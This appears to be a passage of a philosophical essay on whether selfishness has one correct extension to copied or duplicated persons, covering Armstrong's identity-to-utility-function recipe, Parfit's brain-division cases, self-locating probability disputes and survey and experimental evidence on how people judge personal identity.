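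The copy of a physically selfish agent remembers being fifteen and wanting everything for "me". It can keep 1 unit for itself or give 2 units to the body the fifteen-year-old lived in. If it restores its old preference, its choice depends on whether "me" means whoever holds the preference, in which case it keeps the 1 unit, or that original body, in which case it gives the 2 units.

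## Whether one extension of selfishness is the correct one

At fifteen, the agent had one body and one mind, so wanting everything for "me" never required a choice between them. A copy that remembers being fifteen therefore can't use that memory to settle what "me" meant. In 2014 Armstrong concluded that "Which extension of such a wish is truly selfish?" is a badly posed question, and that the answer depends entirely on the agent's values.

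Armstrong argues that people learn the word "selfish" from cases in which each person has one body and lives one unbroken life. Physically and psychologically selfish agents behave alike in all of those cases, so both have every feature that anyone has used to define the word. He compared "selfish agent" to "featherless biped", the ancient definition of a human being that also fits a plucked chicken, because people mistake both partial definitions for complete ones.

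Still, not every utility function is an acceptable extension of selfishness. Armstrong mentions an agent that treats itself at each moment as a new person and doesn't value any of the later ones. It would soon die, and by its own standards that wouldn't matter. But ordinary selfish people care about next week, so its utility function differs from theirs in everyday cases. Averaging over possible selves also fails, because it isn't a consistent ranking of worlds.

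### From theories of identity to utility functions

Armstrong turns any theory of personal identity into a selfish utility function by having the agent value another individual's welfare if and only if the theory counts that individual as the agent. Under Olson's bodily view, the agent cares about one organism, while under a psychological view it cares about whoever inherits its beliefs, memories and preferences. Each view has many versions, which give slightly different utility functions.

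If the recipe is right, two people who agree on every fact about a teleporter can still disagree about whether the traveller survives, but they differ only in what they value. Armstrong thinks this resolves many paradoxes of identity, including the one about the student, the lawyer and the old woman who has forgotten her youth. The contradiction disappears if we ask only whom each of them values.

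However, this solution goes beyond the recipe. The student cares about the old woman, who doesn't care about the student. A theory on which the facts about identity are the same whoever is judging can't produce that pattern, because if the student is the old woman, then the old woman is the student. Armstrong described views of identity as isomorphic with selfish utility functions, but this doesn't hold for theories of this ordinary kind, since each yields a pattern of concern but none yields the pattern in this example.

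Armstrong applies the same method to punishment. Suppose the student committed a crime that the old woman has forgotten. He asks whether the threat of punishing the old woman could have deterred the student, rather than whether they are the same person. If the crime was worth 5 to the student, the punishment would reduce the old woman's welfare by 20, and the student gave her welfare a weight of w, the threat works when 20w > 5, or w > 1/4. Courts can accept amnesia as an excuse as long as it is difficult and dangerous to induce deliberately. If people could easily edit their memories, Armstrong thinks deterrence would require punishing some people we now consider blameless. A court could use this method to judge when a threat would work, but someone who asks whether the old woman is the criminal usually wants to know whether she deserves the punishment.

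### Why people value their own future bodies

Armstrong also offers an evolutionary explanation of why people are so sure that selfishness is a single, definite thing. A gene that makes people protect their future bodies tends to spread, because those bodies will contain the gene. Someone who jumped off a cliff, confident that a different person would hit the ground, would destroy the gene whichever theory of identity is right. An identical twin carries the same genes, but your choices today affect your own body tomorrow far more than your twin's. Selection therefore favours a stronger concern for your own future than for your twin's.

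For our ancestors, having the same body, controlling what happened to it, remembering its past and caring about its future always went together. Armstrong suggests that "the person tomorrow is me" is shorthand for all four. If technology lets people change the first three at will, caring may be all that remains of personal identity.

This account helps his case, because selection couldn't favour bodily selfishness over the psychological kind while nobody was being copied. It may even support a different extension. A duplicate of your body carries all your genes, and if it is in the next room, you can help it almost as easily as yourself. In Dai's choice between 1 unit for the chooser and 2 for the other copy, the chooser's genes would spread faster if the other copy got the 2 units, assuming that the units improve each copy's chances of having children. Creatures that had evolved among duplicating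 machines might well be copy-altruistic. But people have no obligation to adopt whichever values would have spread best, and few try to have as many children as possible.

### Sparrows and penguins

A commenter who liked Armstrong's post disagreed with one step in it, arguing that two extensions of selfishness can agree on every ordinary case without being equally natural. The commenter gave the example of two early humans who agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds, then meet a penguin, which can't fly, and argue about whether it is a bird. Their earlier agreement doesn't show that the question has no best answer.

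We can settle whether penguins are birds because they have feathers and descend from flying birds, and these facts explain far more about an animal than its ability to fly does. To settle the argument about selfishness, someone would have to find a fact that explains ordinary self-concern and still identifies one individual after copying. Armstrong's evolutionary account suggests that there is no such fact, because ordinary self-concern evolved around several features that copying separates. But that account is only a sketch, and the commenter claimed only that a best answer might exist.

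Simplicity is some reason to prefer one extension to another. Someone who had seen only positive numbers might reasonably guess that the function was f(x) = x, since g(x) = |x| is more complicated and fits those numbers no better. The psychological formula similarly adds a clause about doubles, which then needs a threshold of resemblance and a rule for ties. But the bodily formula needs a rule for counting bodies and doesn't cover the case where someone divides evenly, so it isn't clearly simpler once both are complete.

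The commenter also suspected that psychological theories of identity seem plausible only because people assume identity must depend on something they would immediately recognise as valuable. Without this assumption, "Who am I?" could have a correct answer even if "What should I value?" does not.

### Do self-locating probabilities depend on values?

Armstrong reached the same conclusion about self-locating probability. A thirder and a halfer can make identical purchases if they use different decision theories, so he considers it a matter of taste which probabilities to use, or whether to use any.

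Steiner disagreed. He held that a probability encodes a person's information about an event, whether or not the probability affects any decision. When Sleeping Beauty wakes, she could look up the day online. Seeing that it's Monday would be an ordinary event, and her evidence supports some degree of confidence that it would happen, whatever she cares about.

He also pointed out that people with different information can always act alike if their values differ in the right way. Suppose you get a chocolate bar if a coin landed heads. Someone who gives heads a probability of 1/2 and values the bar at £2 will pay £1 for this chance, and so will someone who gives heads a probability of 1/4 and values the bar at £4. Nobody would conclude that the coin's probability is a matter of taste. Armstrong replied that his thirder and halfer have the same values and the same information, and wouldn't agree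 even after talking to each other. This is a real difference between the cases, since the chocolate buyers could compare what they know about the coin.

In the same discussion, lackofcheese used an example to test whether the two probability rules lead to the same choices. A machine tosses two coins. After two heads, it creates three people, one in each of three rooms. After any of the other three results, it creates one person, in a different room for each result. A sign in every room truthfully rules out one of the other rooms. Everyone wants to raise money for charity and has to choose one of two tickets, which pays only if everyone chooses the same one. Ticket A pays $12 after two heads and nothing otherwise. Ticket B pays $6 after two heads and $2.40 otherwise.

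A person sees a sign that reads "This is not Room 3". Under the self-indication assumption, the probability of two heads is 1/2. If she takes a third of the credit for a decision that three people share, she values A at $2.00 and B at $2.20. Under the self-sampling assumption, if she takes full credit, the values depend on the reference class. If it includes everyone the machine creates, the probability of two heads is 1/4, and she values A at $3.00 and B at $3.30. If it leaves out anyone in Room 3 from the start, the probability is 1/3, and she values A at $4.00 and B at $3.60.

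Armstrong recognised this as the old reference class problem, and said it was why he had preferred the self-indication assumption when he still thought such probabilities were meaningful. That concession weakens his claim that the choice is a matter of taste. If a rule gives someone two different answers while her information and values stay the same, she has a reason to avoid it that doesn't depend on whom she cares about.

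His better examples are events that are themselves unclear. Suppose a machine makes ten copies of you and shows one picture to nine of them and another picture to the tenth. You might say you have a 10% chance of seeing the second picture, or 50% if your view of identity doesn't distinguish between identical copies. Steiner agreed that an ill-defined event may have no meaningful probability, but he insisted that what counts as a person is part of how an agent sees the world, and that the agent can't adjust it for convenience.

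Steiner seems right about events such as the number on the door. The woman with the button needs to know how likely she is to be in Room 1, and her wishes don't change that probability. But this doesn't settle which extension of selfishness is correct, because even if she knew the exact odds for the coin and the room, she would still have to decide whether a world containing only Snow White matters to her.

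### Does identity come before concern?

In an earlier post, Armstrong proposed defining our future selves as agents that we can strongly influence and strongly care about. Commenters found counterexamples. Parents influence their children and care about them, so the children would count as the parents' future selves. One commenter joked that his worst enemy would qualify too, since he cared strongly about this enemy and could affect the enemy's life. Armstrong agreed that the definition was incomplete, but thought that any account of future selves should include caring about them.

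Another commenter argued that if we first decide whom to care about and then call those people our future selves, the label makes no difference to any decision. The commenter thought there might instead be a fact about who our future selves are, and that learning it would probably give us a reason to care about them. Armstrong answered that he knew of no such fact that would convince someone who didn't already care.

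A reason can exist without convincing everyone. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain he will feel on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He knows all the facts, and no argument changes his mind, yet most people think he is making a mistake. Someone who believes that identity gives us reasons to care about our future selves could likewise say that a person who doesn't care about hers is making a mistake.

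The belief that concern follows from identity is ancient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* contrasts Plato with the Roman poet Lucretius. Lucretius thought that a person is a union of body and soul, so even if his soul outlived his body, he would have no grounds for anticipating its experiences. Plato disagreed about what a person is, but on this reading both men assumed that identity justifies concern for one's future. If they were right, we can find the correct selfish utility function by first working out what we are.

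### Parfit's third position

Parfit rejected this assumption, but he also thought that some answers about what to value are better than others. In his best-known argument, each half of your brain could support your mental life, and surgeons move the halves into two different bodies. If only one half had survived the operation, you would have survived with it, whichever half it was. When both survive, you can't be identical to both people, because they are two people and you are one, and nothing makes you one rather than the other. Yet your relation to each of them contains everything it would have contained if the other had died, and it would be strange if the survival of both halves counted as your death. Parfit concluded that you can have what matters in survival without identity.

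Parfit (1971), in *Personal identity*, denied that there is always a definite answer to whether some future person would be you, and he also denied that much depends on the answer. He thought that only the logic of identity is all-or-nothing, and that the underlying relation comes in degrees. If a patient's brain were divided and each half transplanted into a new body, he was willing to say that the patient survives as both people, as long as nobody takes "survive" to imply identity.

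Moore and Gottlieb's *Never forget where you came from* summarises two of Parfit's later cases. In the Combined Spectrum, surgeons replace more and more of your cells until the resulting person has nothing in common with you. It is hard to believe that one cell makes the difference between you and somebody else, so "Is it me?" is an empty question in the middle of the range. In the Branch Line, a teleporter builds a replica of a traveller on Mars but leaves the traveller alive on Earth. The replica isn't the traveller, yet Parfit thinks the traveller has just as much reason to care about it as about himself.

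According to the lecture notes *What Matters in Survival*, Parfit thinks we should value psychological continuity and connectedness even when they hold without identity. He would therefore think that a physically selfish agent values the wrong thing. But his view doesn't match Armstrong's psychologically selfish agent either, because that agent ignores its double while its own body exists. Caring about the replica on Mars while the original is alive is closer to copy-altruism.

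The surgery argument assumes that your reason to care about one successor can't depend on whether another exists. Applied to utility functions, this assumption counts against the psychological formula, which values Snow White only if Sleeping Beauty is missing. It doesn't count against the bodily formula, which values the same body whoever else is around, or against adding up the welfare of all one's copies, so it doesn't settle which extension is correct. A defender of the psychological formula could reject the assumption and appeal to Armstrong's religious convert, whom you might help grudgingly until a more congenial duplicate came along.

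### Survival that depends on concern

In *Conativism about Personal Identity*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller survey views on which being the same person depends partly on desires, behaviour and conventions. In public versions, a community's practices count, so a traveller might survive teleportation because her society treats whoever arrives as the person who left. In private versions, the traveller's own attitudes count, so a psychologically selfish traveller might survive a trip that would kill a physically selfish one, and each would be right about whether she herself survives.

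*Assessor Relative Conativism* develops a version in which the truth can also vary with the person judging it. "The student is the old woman" could be true when the student assesses it and false when the old woman does, which reproduces Armstrong's one-sided pattern of concern as a claim about identity. Miller, in *Personal-identity non-cognitivism*, considers sentences such as "I would survive a beheading", which a non-cognitivist takes to express an attitude towards a future person instead of describing a fact. *Surviving, to Some Degree* argues from people's patterns of concern that being the same person comes in degrees, a view that suits agents that give partial credit to near-copies.

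If your attitudes decide who you will be, as private versions claim, you could apparently escape tomorrow's toothache by ceasing to care about the person who will have it. A defender can reply that hardly anyone can drop this concern at will, and that the person who wakes up in pain will probably remember you as her earlier self. But someone who dreads the toothache thinks it will be hers whether or not she cares about that person. Armstrong can avoid this difficulty by talking only about what agents value and leaving open who they are.

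### What people say and value

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 of the 7,685 academic philosophers in its target group answered. About 44% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity, 19% a biological view, and 15% the view that identity is a further fact. Respondents were also asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter. About 35% said the traveller survives and 40% said the traveller dies. The others were undecided or gave a different kind of answer.

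These figures show that experts disagree, but not how many are physically selfish. The survey question was whether the traveller survives, and a philosopher who agrees with Parfit could answer "death" and still care about the replica as much as about herself.

Experiments with copied objects come closer to measuring what people value. In *Children Prefer Certain Individuals over Perfect Duplicates*, Hood and Bloom (2008) used a conjuring trick to persuade young children that a machine could copy things. The children were less willing to accept a copy of an object they were attached to, such as a blanket they slept with, than a copy of a favourite toy. They also often valued a possession of Queen Elizabeth II more than its duplicate. Children can evidently care about a particular object and not just its properties, which is how a physically selfish agent cares about its body. But a child's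 attachment to a blanket may differ from her concern for herself. The original also always existed, so the experiment didn't test the case that separates Armstrong's two agents, in which only the double ever exists.

In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri (2018) asked people about stories in which one person seems to end up in two places. Participants consistently judged that the same person was in both places at once, which most philosophical theories rule out. If people's concern follows these judgments, they should care about both copies, unlike either of Armstrong's selfish agents.

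Other researchers have measured how connected people feel to their future selves. In 2009 Hal Hershfield and colleagues adapted a scale that shows seven pairs of circles, each overlapping more than the last, and asked people which pair best represented their present and future selves. Hershfield, and later Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky, found that people who feel more connected to their future selves care more about the future. This suggests that self-concern comes in degrees even in ordinary life. But we can't infer from these studies how people would divide their concern between two successors, because every participant expected to have only one.

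Whether better evidence could identify the correct extension depends on what "correct" means. If it means the extension that best fits how people use the word "selfish", then experiments are the right way to look for it, though they might show that usage is divided. If it means what a person has reason to value, popularity can't settle the matter, just as a survey couldn't make it reasonable to ignore pain on Tuesdays. On Armstrong's view, evidence can only show which utility function a particular person already has. Someone who has never had any preference about doubles may not have a complete utility function.
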